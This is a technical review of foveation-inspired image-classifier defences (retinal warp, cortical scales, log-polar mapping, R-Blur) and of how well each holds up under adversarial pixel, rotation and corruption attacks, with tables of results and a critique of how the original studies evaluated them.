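Most of the experiments used ImageNet10, which has ten visually distinct animal classes from ImageNet, such as giant panda, king crab and tree frog. Some used 100 random classes, the full ImageNet, or CIFAR-10. The cortical model has only two scales for CIFAR-10's tiny images. The table gives the percentage of unattacked images for which the network's first choice was correct.

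| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet10 | ImageNet100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.1 | 89.4 | 76.8 | 59.5 |
| Coarse | 87.7 | 91.2 | 78.4 | 61.3 |
| Retinal | 88.9 | 90.2 | 78.2 | 62.9 |
| Cortical | 85.2 | 88.6 | 73.6 | 56.3 |

The warp reduces accuracy little or not at all, and the retinal model is the most accurate on ImageNet. Its lead of 1.6 points over the coarse model is uncertain, because each figure comes from a single trained network and the test set appears to be a reduced one of 5,000 photographs, in which 1.6 points is 81 photographs. The cortical model scores 3 points below the standard model on ImageNet and 5 below the coarse one.

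### Accuracy under attack

In the published reviews of the paper by Vuyyuru and colleagues, one reviewer called the usual 5 or 20 attack steps far too few and asked for at least 250 smaller ones. *Supplementary Material for Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) reports runs of up to 1,000 steps of size ε/20 on ImageNet10. These are the resulting accuracies, in per cent, for L∞ budgets.

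| Budget ε | Standard | Coarse | Retinal | Cortical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.4 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 88.6 |
| 0.001 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 86.4 | 82.0 (500 steps) |
| 0.005 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 43.4 | 41.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.005, the retinal model is more than twice as accurate as the standard one, with a gap of 24 points. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 photographs, and the gap is far too large for a set of that size to be due to chance in which images were chosen. The gap shrinks to about 5 points at 0.01, and at 0.02 the retinal model gets only one photograph right.

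The gain looks smaller when measured by how large a perturbation the attacker needs. Based on interpolation between the rows, the retinal model's accuracy falls to the standard model's 19.2% at a perturbation size of roughly 0.007 to 0.008, so the warp forces the attacker to use a perturbation about one and a half times as large. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, or 0.0157, falls between the last two rows. At that limit, both the retinal and the cortical model would score below 10% on a task with only ten classes.

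Vuyyuru and colleagues describe the improvement as 0 to 30 points for budgets up to 0.02. That range covers several definitions of a successful attack, some of them more lenient to the model. One counts an attack as a failure if the correct label stays in the network's top three, which is an easy standard to meet with only ten classes. By that definition, the retinal model keeps 84% accuracy at 0.005 and 60% at 0.01 under a five-step attack.

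### Is the gain an artefact of the attack?

A warp around a fixed point only copies and drops pixels, so it has no obvious way to mask gradients. The five test points are also fixed, so the attacker does not have to average over random draws. Vuyyuru and colleagues still ran a series of checks, some much more useful than others.

The longer attacks are the most convincing check. When the number of attack steps increased from 20 to 1,000, the retinal model's accuracy at 0.005 stayed at 43.4%, and the cortical model's fell from 42.8% to 41.8%. The largest drop in either model was from 11.8% to 9.4%, for the cortical model at 0.01.

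PGD also reduced accuracy at least as much as the one-step fast gradient sign method at every budget. At a budget of 0.02, the retinal model's top-three accuracy was 54% against the one-step attack and 24% against PGD. At a budget of 0.5, its accuracy under PGD fell to zero, as it should with a budget that large.

The transfer attack measures how much an attacker gains by knowing about the warp. Vuyyuru and colleagues computed perturbations on the standard network, with a budget of 0.005, and passed the perturbed images to the foveated models. They also attacked the foveated models directly, on a slightly different set of images.

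| Model | Accuracy after transfer attack (%) | Accuracy after direct attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal | 93.3 | 56.1 |
| Cortical | 88.7 | 54.9 |

The direct attack is stronger than the transfer attack, as it should be if the gradients are sound. As with cropping, testing with only the transfer attack would have made the warp look like an almost complete defence.

The boundary attack provides weaker evidence. It uses only the model's answers, starting from an image of the wrong class and moving step by step towards the original while the answer stays wrong. Vuyyuru and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps on one photograph of a panda and for 10,000 steps on ten photographs, and PGD always found a smaller perturbation. On the panda, the boundary attack's perturbation was more than 100 times as large as PGD's by their distance measure. With enough steps, the boundary attack should do at least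 as well as PGD, as a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, so it probably had not finished. If so, its results cannot rule out adversarial images that PGD missed.

A check with approximate gradients has a similar weakness. When a defence contains a step that blocks gradients, evaluators can run the real step forwards but substitute a simpler function when calculating the gradient. Vuyyuru and colleagues substituted a function that leaves the image unchanged for the warp. PGD with this approximation failed in up to 300 steps on two test photographs, while PGD with the exact gradient succeeded in 5 or 10. But the warp moves pixels, so the approximation assigns much of the gradient to the wrong places. The approximate attack would probably fail whether or not the exact gradients were misleading.

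Vuyyuru and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that causes a mistake. Under this attack, the retinal model was 81% accurate, the cortical model 76%, and the undefended standard network 69%. A properly tuned attack of this kind should fool an undefended network on almost every image, so these accuracies are not evidence of robustness, although the ranking agrees with the PGD results.

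The main omission is random restarts, in which the attacker repeats PGD from several starting points and keeps the best result. The reviewer who had asked for longer attacks did not expect restarts to change much, because the sampling is so well behaved. Together, the checks make it likely that the gain at 0.005 is real. Vuyyuru and colleagues give no error bars, so it is unclear how much the gain would vary between networks trained with different random seeds.

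### What the ablations isolate

Vuyyuru and colleagues ran ablations on the retinal model, removing or replacing one part to find out whether the benefit depended on it. The coarse model also takes several looks at random places during training and averages five views at test, yet it is no more robust than the standard model, so several looks are not enough to improve robustness. They then enlarged each of the coarse model's crops evenly to test whether stretching the image helps by itself. This uniform resampling made the network less robust than the better of the two baselines, the standard and coarse models.

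They concluded that uneven sampling is the main factor, and speculated that it leads the network to learn larger, more robust features. The ablation does not establish that conclusion. Uniform enlargement repeats pixels everywhere and drops none within the crop, while the warp repeats pixels in the centre and drops them further out. The benefit could therefore come from losing peripheral detail, and uneven sampling might be just one way to lose it. Testing this would require a control that drops the same number of pixels evenly across the image. Another reviewer complained that such a small change in the sampling had opposite effects on robustness, and that nobody had explained why.

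The role of averaging is also unclear. Five overlapping crops show the same pixels at the same scale, but five warps show a given pixel at different sizes, and some may leave it out. A perturbation has to work in all these versions, so averaging may help the retinal model more than the coarse one. Results for a single fixation point would settle this, but Vuyyuru and colleagues averaged over five fixation points in all their ablations.

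They tested three partial versions of the cortical model. Splitting the network into several branches without using different scales either had no effect on robustness or reduced it. Applying a Gaussian blur to the coarse model's crops improved robustness slightly. Keeping only the branch with the largest crop, which the model shrinks most, helped more, though still less than using all four scales. This last result is better evidence for the role of larger features, because a network that receives only the shrunken crop has no fine detail to use. The results also suggest that combining scales improves robustness further. Averaging across the branches, taking the maximum across them, and randomly dropping 75% of their combined output during training each worked better than the method in the main experiments, so the best way to combine scales remains unclear.

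Applying the warp and then the four crops gave no more robustness than either mechanism alone. The two may well protect the network in the same way, since combining them would be expected to add some benefit if they worked differently.

These experiments only partly decide between the signal-removal and feature-learning explanations. Much of the gain at 0.005 remains when the attacker computes gradients through the warp, which favours feature learning. But a warp can also weaken an L∞ attack when the weights are held fixed, wherever it merges gradients of opposite sign. To test this, the experiments would also have needed to add the warp to a network trained on ordinary images and attack the two together. In networks made robust by adversarial training, strong perturbations tend to look meaningful to people. Vuyyuru and colleagues found that large perturbations for the retinal and cortical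 models looked no more meaningful than those for the coarse model, which counts against a large change in the features.

### Dependence on the norm

The retinal and cortical models gained most under L∞ attacks, less under L2 and least under L1. The linear analysis of sampling transforms predicts this order for the retinal model. The warp repeats a pixel at the fixation point about 3.5 times. This repetition doesn't help an L∞ attacker, but it can make the pixel up to 1.9 times as useful to an L2 attacker and up to 3.5 times as useful to an L1 attacker.

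The figures of 1.9 and 3.5 are upper limits for one view. A pixel at the centre of one warp lies further out in the other four, and each view contributes only a fifth of the final score. The cortical model shows the same order even though it never enlarges anything, but it reuses its central pixels in all four crops, so the explanation may still apply. Vuyyuru and colleagues compared the norms with a five-step attack and the lenient top-three criterion, so the order is more reliable than the size of the differences.

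### Comparison with adversarial training and with people

On CIFAR-10, Vuyyuru and colleagues compared their models with a publicly available, adversarially trained network. Under a five-step L∞ attack, that network kept 82.1% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.005, 76.6% at 0.01 and 31.3% at 0.05. The retinal and cortical models did better than the baselines but worse than this network, and their accuracy fell to about zero at 0.05. The adversarially trained network is a much larger ResNet variant than theirs, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but size alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points at 0.05. They did not make this comparison on ImageNet.

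In their conclusion they suggest that uneven sampling and multiple scales may partly explain why people resist small perturbations, and that a separate mechanism, similar to an anomaly detector, might deal with larger ones. This would fit if people began to notice perturbations at about the budget where the models fail, which is 0.02. But their own preliminary inspection put the point of visibility at a budget of around 0.2 or 0.5, at least ten times higher. Luo and colleagues' estimate, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel, is much lower but still well above 0.02. On either estimate, a range of perturbations that people do not notice defeats the retinal and cortical models completely.

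### Later tests of the warp

In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) attacked the retinal model again, along with three other biologically inspired models. They used a stronger attack, APGD, with L∞ budgets from 0.25/255 to 8/255. They tested the retinal model on CIFAR-10, the dataset that suits it least because of its low resolution. At small budgets, the biologically inspired models were comparable to adversarially trained networks and sometimes better, but they fell behind at 4/255 and 8/255. Robust accuracies for the four models as a group were at least 3% below the published ones, with the largest drop in a model that has no retinal sampling. On larger images, peripheral blur is a strong competitor to the warp. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that a model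 with such blur was up to 33 points more accurate under attack.

Machiraju and colleagues also tested the models on common corruptions, which are ordinary image damage that no attacker designed. The table shows percentage accuracy on some of these corruptions and the average over all 15.

| Corruption | Standard training | Retinal model | Adversarial training (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 39.5 | 46.8 | 79.4 |
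| Defocus blur | 77.5 | 87.7 | 79.6 |
| Zoom blur | 70.3 | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| Pixelation | 67.0 | 86.0 | 82.5 |
| Fog | 81.4 | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| Low contrast | 66.5 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| Average of all 15 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 75.4 |

The retinal model matches adversarial training on average but does well on different distortions. It does best on blur and pixelation, which remove fine detail, and gains only 7 points on Gaussian noise, which adds fine detail. This fits the idea that the network has learned to rely on larger features. When Machiraju and colleagues filtered fine detail out of the test images and gradually restored it, the biologically inspired models' accuracy rose most as medium-sized detail returned.

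Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. The warp repeats pixels around the fixation point, so the network trains on images whose centres already look enlarged and coarse, much like the blurred and pixelated test images. The warp doesn't prepare the network for noise in a similar way. It copies individual pixels without averaging them with their neighbours, so the pixels it keeps in the periphery retain all their noise or adversarial perturbation.

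## Log-polar mapping of the image

The retinal warp enlarges the middle of a picture but keeps circles around the fixation point circular. Log-polar mapping also changes the layout by cutting the image along a line from the fixation point outwards and unrolling it into a rectangle, with the angle along one axis and the logarithm of the distance along the other. The result is closer to the map in V1, and it helps a classifier cope with rotated and resized objects. The mapping gives no comparable reason to expect robustness to small pixel changes, and the evidence for such robustness comes mainly from a single experiment.

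### From cortical magnification to a logarithm

For a fixation point (x₀, y₀), the pixel at (x, y) has the log-polar coordinates

ρ = ln √( (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² )

θ = the angle of (x − x₀, y − y₀), from 0° to 360°

To build the mapped image, a program works backwards. For each point (ρ, θ) of a regular grid, it reads the original image at

x = x₀ + e^ρ · cos θ,  y = y₀ + e^ρ · sin θ

The sampling position in the original image usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. Kurbiel and Khaleghian (2020), in *RetinotopicNet*, point out that gradients can then pass through the mapping to both the pixels and the fixation point, so a network can learn by gradient descent where to fixate.

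The logarithm follows from the formula for cortical magnification, M(E) = M₀ / (1 + E/E₂). Adding up the millimetres of cortex between the centre of gaze and an eccentricity E gives the distance

D(E) = ∫₀ᴱ M₀ / (1 + e/E₂) de = M₀E₂ · ln(1 + E/E₂)

When E is much larger than E₂, the 1 inside the logarithm is negligible and D is close to M₀E₂ · ln(E/E₂). Each doubling of eccentricity then takes up the same length of cortex, M₀E₂ · ln 2, which is 12.0 mm with Horton and Hoyt's values. This approximation is not accurate near the centre of gaze.

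| Doubling of eccentricity | Cortex by the full formula (mm) | Cortex by a pure logarithm (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10° to 20° | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| 1° to 2° | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| 0.1° to 0.2° | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| 0.01° to 0.02° | 0.2 | 12.0 |

In the angular direction, a ring at eccentricity E is about 2πE degrees long, so it occupies 2πE · M(E) millimetres of cortex if magnification is equal in all directions. As E grows, this length approaches 2πM₀E₂, reaching 57% of that limit at 1° and 93% at 10°. Outside the centre, the map in V1 is therefore roughly a stack of equally long rings at logarithmic distances, as in a log-polar grid.

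At the fixation point, the distance is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A pure logarithm would need another 12 mm of cortex for every halving of eccentricity, without end. To avoid this, designers of image models either add a constant inside the logarithm, as Blauch and colleagues do with their magnification function 1/(r + a), or leave out a small disc around the fixation point. *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jérémie, Daucé and Perrinet, 2026) leaves out a disc, starting its grid at 1/32 of the distance to the edge, or 3.5 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

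Log-polar grids can be small because they need few points in the periphery. *FoAViS* (2026), a model that learns where to look, samples each glimpse at 64 angles and 64 distances, or 4,096 points, whatever the size of the image.

### Rotation and scaling become shifts

Suppose an object doubles in size and turns by 90° around the fixation point. Every point's distance from the fixation point doubles, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its ρ, and its angle increases by 90°. The table shows three points of the object before and after the change, with the fixation point at (0, 0).

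| Point before | ρ | θ | Point after | ρ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0° | (0, 2) | 0.69 | 90° |
| (3, 4) | 1.61 | 53° | (−8, 6) | 2.30 | 143° |
| (0, −2) | 0.69 | 270° | (4, 0) | 1.39 | 0° |

In the log-polar image, the whole object has shifted without changing shape. Convolutional networks, such as ResNets, handle such shifts well because they apply the same small filters at every position. A shifted input therefore produces shifted filter outputs, a property called equivariance. Later layers pool these outputs over wide areas, so the final answer is nearly invariant, meaning it hardly changes.

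The third point passes 360° and starts again at 0°, so it leaves the rectangle at one edge and comes back at the opposite edge. A filter at the edge needs values from beyond it, which ordinary networks fill in with zeros. In a log-polar image, those zeros would create a false border along an arbitrary line through the scene. Wrap-around padding instead copies the rows from the opposite edge, which are the actual neighbours. It suits only the angle axis, since the smallest and largest distances are not neighbours. On the distance axis, *Polar Transformer Networks* (Esteves, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues, 2017) pads with zeros, while Kurbiel and Khaleghian mirror the image. Jérémie and colleagues found that wrap-around padding made little difference overall.

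The distance axis has two ends, so a change in an object's size is never a perfect shift along it. Jérémie and colleagues' grid spans five doublings of distance. When the object doubles in size, the content of the outermost fifth moves off the grid, and the innermost fifth fills with detail that was previously inside the central disc the grid leaves out.

Moving the fixation point shifts different parts of the log-polar image by different amounts. Suppose it moves two units to the right in the example. A point one unit to the right of the old fixation point is now one unit to the left of the new one, so its ρ stays at 0 while its angle changes by 180°. A point 100 units to the right of the old fixation point keeps its angle, and its ρ falls only from 4.61 to 4.58. The point (0, 2) goes from ρ = 0.69 and 90° to ρ = 1.04 and 135°. No single shift describes all three changes, so a log-polar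 network loses much of an ordinary network's tolerance to changes in position.

### Accuracy on rotated, resized and moved objects

Esteves and colleagues dealt with position by training a first network to choose the fixation point. This network produces a heat map of the image, and the map's centre of mass becomes the origin of the log-polar grid. They preferred the centre of mass to the highest point because it depends on every value in the map, which gives the network a useful gradient. A second network then classifies the log-polar image.

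They tested this on handwritten digits. In the hardest set, a digit could appear at any angle and anywhere in a cluttered image, enlarged up to 2.4 times. The table gives the error rates in per cent. The networks in the first column of results were smaller than the others and were trained without additional rotated images.

| Network | Rotated digits | Rotated digits, extra rotations in training | Rotated, resized and moved digits |
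|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.76 | 1.53 | 11.73 |
| Log-polar, fixation at the centre | 2.60 | 1.37 | 15.46 |
| Log-polar, learned fixation | 1.83 | 1.14 | 5.03 |

With a fixed central fixation point, the log-polar network is more accurate than an ordinary network on centred digits but less accurate when the digits' positions vary. Its advantage on rotated digits also shrinks when larger networks are trained on extra rotations, so an ordinary network can learn much of the same tolerance to rotation from data. On photographs of house numbers, excluding the digits 6 and 9, rotation raised the error of an ordinary ResNet from 2.09% to 5.39% and that of the log-polar network from 2.85% to 3.96%.

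These rotations were random. Jérémie and colleagues looked for the worst rotation for each image, which makes their test adversarial, although the attacker rotates the image rather than changing individual pixels. They retrained one copy of a 101-layer ResNet, already trained on ImageNet, with log-polar images. For comparison, they retrained another copy with ordinary images under a circular mask, so that both networks covered the same area. In a second round of training and testing, they centred each image on the object's annotated bounding box.

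Jérémie and colleagues simulated an attacker who could rotate the image in steps of 15°, shrink it to as little as a tenth of its size, or move it to one of 121 positions. Each time, they kept the version with the highest loss. These are the accuracies in per cent on 50,000 photographs.

| Network | No attack | Worst rotation | Worst shrinking | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 81.7 | 46.1 | chance | 55.9 |
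| Ordinary images, retrained | 78.5 | 39.3 | chance | 52 |
| Log-polar images | 74.3 | 47.0 | 51.0 | 8 |
| Ordinary images, centred on the object | 82.5 | 37.4 | chance | 57.5 |
| Log-polar images, centred on the object | 77.4 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 10.1 |

The log-polar mapping lowers ordinary accuracy by 4 to 5 points and raises accuracy under the worst rotation by 8 to 18 points. It makes the largest difference for shrunken images, where the other networks' accuracy drops to chance. All the networks fail on enlarged images. When the image is shifted to the worst position, the log-polar networks' accuracy falls to about 10%, as expected from the geometry of the mapping.

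Even the protection against rotation is incomplete. When Jérémie and colleagues rotated all images by the same angle, the accuracy of the centred log-polar network never fell below 76.4%. When each image was rotated by its own worst angle, accuracy fell to 55.4%, because many images fail at some angle and that angle differs between images. The loss of 22 points is similar to the 26 points that the original ResNet loses under the worst change of position. Rotating an image shifts its log-polar version, so the network seems to have inherited the imperfect tolerance to shifts of ordinary ResNets.

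Jérémie and colleagues regard the sensitivity to position as useful for finding objects. They ran each network at 121 fixation points and chose the one that gave the highest score for the correct label. For the log-polar network, this point fell inside the object's bounding box in 85.1% of the images, compared with 78.7% for the network retrained on ordinary images. Using this point raised accuracy to about 96% for all the networks, but a classifier could not do this in practice because choosing the point requires knowing the label.

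### Pixel perturbations are a different problem

Invariance to rotation and size restricts a network's behaviour very little. An attacker can change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image separately. A slight rotation changes these values in one particular combination and a slight enlargement in another, so a network that ignored both completely would still leave the attacker 150,526 independent ways to change the image.

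Invariance can even help the attacker. If a network always gives the same label to an image and its rotated copies, then a perturbation that makes it mislabel the image will also make it mislabel every rotated copy, provided the perturbation is rotated by the same angle.

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the two kinds of robustness. Their networks obtained equivariance from specially constructed filters rather than log-polar images. On CIFAR-10, rotations of up to 10° fooled an ordinary ResNet in 77.9% of attempts and an equivariant version in 52.1%. On ImageNet, rotations fooled the ordinary network in 6.5% of attempts and the equivariant one in 5.4%, but the equivariant network was slightly more vulnerable to shifts. On handwritten digits, rotations and shifts together fooled one of the two equivariant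 designs in 20.5% of attempts, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary network.

Dumont and colleagues then tried two pixel attacks, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. In almost all cases, both attacks completely fooled the networks, equivariant or not. Dumont and colleagues give no detailed figures for these attacks but conclude that equivariance added no significant robustness.

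Unlike theirs, a log-polar network also samples the image unevenly, which could provide some protection in the same way as the retinal warp. For a fixed fixation point, the mapping only takes weighted averages of pixels, so it cannot strengthen an L∞ attack on a network whose weights stay the same, and may weaken it.

Under the other norms, the central pixels can help an attacker. If a grid like that of Jérémie and colleagues, with 224 angles and 224 distances at even logarithmic steps, is applied to an image 224 pixels wide, its inner edge has about 190 grid points for every pixel. By the rule for copied pixels, the pixels there are up to 14 times as useful to an L2 attacker and up to 190 times as useful to an L1 attacker, compared with limits of 1.9 and 3.5 for the retinal warp.

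The grid points are sparser than the pixels beyond about 48 pixels from the fixation point, and at the edge there is one for every 5.5 pixels. Since each grid point averages only the four nearest pixels, the mapping skips some peripheral pixels but does little to smooth out a perturbation in the rest. Blurring the periphery properly would require filtering the image before mapping it.

### Kiritani and Ono's recurrent model

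Kiritani and Ono (2020), in *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping Is Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, combined log-polar sampling with moving fixation points and tested the resulting model against pixel attacks. The model takes ten glimpses of an image and passes each through two separate pathways, named after the "what" and "where" streams of the brain. Each pathway is a convolutional network followed by a recurrent network, which carries over information from earlier glimpses. The "what" pathway produces the class scores, and the scores after the last glimpse are the model's output.

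The "where" pathway chooses the next fixation point by calculating a preferred position and adding random noise with a fixed spread. The first fixation point is also random, within a central square whose sides are a quarter the length of the image's longer side. Two runs on the same image can therefore use different fixation points and give different answers. Averaging the scores of 20 runs gave 64.8% accuracy on ImageNet. On Esteves and colleagues' hardest set of digits, the model's error rate was 5.00%, practically the same as their 5.03%.

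Kiritani and Ono's printed sampling equations contain some slips. They measure the angle from the first fixation point (x₀, y₀) and not from the current one (xₜ, yₜ), they leave out the offset when reading the image, and they appear to have a minus sign in place of a plus. In a glimpse with H distances and W angles, the value at position h, w should be

X[h, w] = I( xₜ + e^(ρₕ) · cos θ_w, yₜ + e^(ρₕ) · sin θ_w )

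ρₕ = ( (h − 1) · ρ_max + (H − h) · ρ_min ) / (H − 1)

θ_w = −π + 2πw/W

where I is the interpolated image, h runs from 1 to H, and w from 0 to W − 1. This agrees with the grid that Kurbiel and Khaleghian use. The mistakes are probably confined to the text. Without the offset, the model would see the same view wherever it looked, and it could hardly have recognised digits scattered across the image.

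Kiritani and Ono attacked the model with an L∞ budget of 2/255 (0.0078), half the usual limit for ImageNet. They ran PGD for up to 300 steps of 0.2/255. They also ran SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which needs no access to gradients because it estimates them by adding small random patterns to the image and comparing the resulting losses. SPSA used a batch of 8,192 at each step. They tested images at their original size, padded to a square, and images reduced and cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. They attacked only images the model had classified correctly, but the last column gives robust accuracy over all the images.

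| Attack | Image size | Correct before the attack | Fooled | Share fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 224 × 224 | 498 of 1,000 | 436 | 88% | 6% |
| PGD | Original | 559 of 1,000 | 269 | 48% | 29% |
| SPSA | 224 × 224 | 156 of 300 | 55 | 35% | 34% |
| SPSA | Original | 176 of 300 | 17 | 10% | 53% |

Kiritani and Ono describe the model as resistant to both attacks, especially at the original image size. That description does not fit the smaller size, where PGD fooled 88% of the images. They did not attack an undefended network for comparison, but it would probably have scored close to zero. Vuyyuru and colleagues' standard network, on an easier task with ten classes, kept 19% accuracy at a budget of 0.005 and 1% at 0.01. The 29% at the original size would therefore be a considerable improvement if it held up under a stronger attack.

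There are good reasons to doubt that it would. Kiritani and Ono computed the gradient only through the "what" pathway, so their attack left out the effect of pixel changes on where the model looks next. It could have included much of this effect, because each new fixation point is the preferred position plus noise, and the preferred position has an ordinary gradient.

The fixation points are also random, but Kiritani and Ono ran the model only once per evaluation in their attacks, so each gradient described only one sequence of glimpses. Expectation over transformation would have averaged gradients over many sequences. The randomness also affects SPSA, because some of the differences in loss it measures come from changes in where the model looks, not from the added patterns. SPSA's lower success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

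Randomness might also explain why the larger images were harder to attack. The glimpse has a fixed number of grid points, so the points are further apart in a larger image, and a small change in the fixation point makes the model read different pixels. A perturbation made for one sequence of glimpses would then work less well on another. But the two sets of images were also cropped differently, and Kiritani and Ono did not test the explanations separately.

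Some of the counted attack successes may also be mistakes the model would have made without any perturbation, since a model that answers correctly in one run can get the same image wrong in the next. Kiritani and Ono do not report running the unattacked images a second time, which would have shown how often this happens. They do mention that PGD succeeded more often when they reduced the step size from 0.5/255 to 0.2/255, so the measured robustness depended on how well they had tuned the attack.

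It is also unclear what the log-polar mapping contributed, because Kiritani and Ono did not attack a square-glimpse version of their model with the same settings. They note that earlier researchers had found a square-glimpse model to be an inadequate defence. Testing their suggestion that the model learns more robust features would require that comparison and an attack that accounts for the random fixation points. Jérémie and colleagues' 2026 paper covers only rotations and changes of size and position, and nobody appears to have published a test of a log-polar network against pixel perturbations in 2025 or 2026.

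## Blurring and greying the periphery

Unlike the retinal warp and the log-polar grid, which move pixels, R-Blur (short for retina blur) leaves every pixel in place. It blurs the image and removes its colour increasingly with distance from the fixation point. Shah, Kashaf and Raj introduced it in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*. Under attack, networks trained on the blurred images were clearly more accurate than networks with the retinal warp. But much of the gain comes from the random noise that R-Blur also adds to the image. Training with noise improves robustness even without foveation.

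### From a sharp image to a blurred one

R-Blur first adds Gaussian noise, an independent random number for every pixel value, to imitate the irregular firing of the retina's receptors. For ImageNet the noise had a standard deviation of 0.125 (about 32/255), roughly 16 times the largest L∞ budget in the tests.

The next step calculates the eccentricity of each pixel:

e = max( |x − x_f|, |y − y_f| ) / W

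Here (x_f, y_f) is the fixation point and W is the width of the visual field, 224 pixels in these examples. The formula uses the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances instead of the straight-line distance, so points of equal eccentricity form a square. A program can then blur whole rectangular slices of the image at once. This is somewhat less realistic, because a pixel in the corner of the square is 41% further from the fixation point than one in the middle of a side.

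Two acuity curves then set the sharpness at each eccentricity. One describes the colour vision of the cones and peaks at the fixation point. The other describes the colourless vision of the rods, the receptors that work in dim light, and is lowest there. Both use the function

D(e) = max( (1/2s) · exp(−e/s), 1 / (πc · (1 + (e/c)²)) ), with c = 2.5s

The first expression is the density of a Laplace distribution, which drops steeply near the fixation point. The second is the density of a Cauchy distribution, which drops more slowly and is the larger of the two further out. Colour acuity D_C is D(e) with s = 0.12. Grey acuity D_R is 0.12 · (1 − D(e)) with s = 0.09.

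R-Blur makes a colour copy and a grey copy of the noisy image and applies a Gaussian blur to each, replacing every pixel with a bell-shaped weighted average of its surroundings. The standard deviation of the bell curve, in pixels, is

σ = βW(1 − D), with β = 0.05

where D is the acuity for the copy in question. The final image mixes the two copies, v_c and v_g, in proportion to their acuities:

v = (v_c · D_C + v_g · D_R) / (D_C + D_R)

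The printed formulas need one correction, because the colour curve equals 1/(2 · 0.12), or about 4.2, at the fixation point, which would make the blur width negative. Scaling both curves to a peak of 1 gives the colour copy a maximum blur of 11.0 pixels, close to the 10.9 that Shah and colleagues mention, so they probably used a similar scaling. At an eccentricity of 0.1, the scaled colour acuity is exp(−0.1/0.12), or 0.435, and the blur width is 0.05 · 224 · (1 − 0.435), or 6.3 pixels. The table applies the same calculation to three places in the image.

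| Eccentricity | Distance (pixels) | Colour acuity | Blur of the colour copy (pixels) | Share of colour in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.43 | 6.3 | about 85% |
| 0.5 | 112 | 0.07 | 10.4 | 37% |

The last row represents the edge of the image when the fixation point is at the centre. The grey copy has a blur of roughly 10 or 11 pixels everywhere, so it adds little detail at any distance from that point.

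To save time, R-Blur groups similar acuity values into a few levels and uses one blur for each level. A setting called the viewing distance moves these levels outwards to bring more of the image into focus. This setting varied at random during training, and in the tests it produced a sharp square 48 pixels wide, about 5% of the image. A pixel 22 pixels from the fixation point therefore stayed sharp, although the formula alone would have blurred it by 6.3 pixels.

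Outside the square, the blur is much stronger than the loss of acuity in people. Suppose the image fills 30° of a person's view, so each pixel covers 8 minutes of arc. At the edge of the image, 15° from the centre, the adults in *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision* could still resolve a gap of 11.4 minutes of arc, or 1.4 pixels. The standard deviation of the blur there is more than seven times the size of that gap.

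### Accuracy under attack

Shah and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on ImageNet and on Ecoset, a collection of 1.4 million photographs in 565 classes of everyday objects. They drew random fixation points during training. For the tests, they used a gaze-prediction network to choose five points on each clean image, kept the same points during the attack, and averaged the class scores over them.

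The R-Blur paper compares its method with several other defences. The random affine network averages its scores over five slightly rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the image, to test whether several views alone are enough for robustness. The V1 front end replaces a network's first layers with fixed filters and random noise that imitate neurons in V1. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 0.008, the largest L∞ budget in the tests.

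The attack was APGD with 25 steps, run on 2,000 ImageNet and 1,130 Ecoset photographs. The L∞ budgets were 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, or about 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255. The L2 budgets were 0.5, 1 and 2. The "attacked" columns give the average accuracy in per cent, apparently over both norms and all budgets.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Ecoset, clean | Ecoset, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
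| Plain ResNet | 70.3 | 0.1 | 71.2 | 0.8 |
| Random affine | 68.3 | 2.0 | 67.6 | 3.6 |
| Retinal warp | 67.7 | 2.2 | 71.1 | 4.5 |
| V1 front end | 68.7 | 11.9 | 72.0 | 16.1 |
| R-Blur | 60.5 | 17.2 | 63.3 | 23.8 |
| Adversarial training | 61.3 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 47.5 |

R-Blur is the most robust of the biologically inspired models on both datasets, but it is also the only one that loses much accuracy on clean images, about 10 points on ImageNet and 8 on Ecoset. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained model loses about as much clean accuracy as R-Blur but is two and a half times as accurate under attack.

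Accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows, which the averages don't show. These are the accuracies in per cent for each L∞ budget, including results for CIFAR-10 and Ecoset-10, a ten-class subset of Ecoset.

| Dataset | Number of classes | Plain ResNet at 0.002 / 0.004 / 0.008 | R-Blur at 0.002 / 0.004 / 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 56 / 18 / 0 | 84 / 77 / 57 |
| Ecoset-10 | 10 | 27 / 2 / 0 | 81 / 70 / 44 |
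| Ecoset | 565 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 44 / 26 / 6 |
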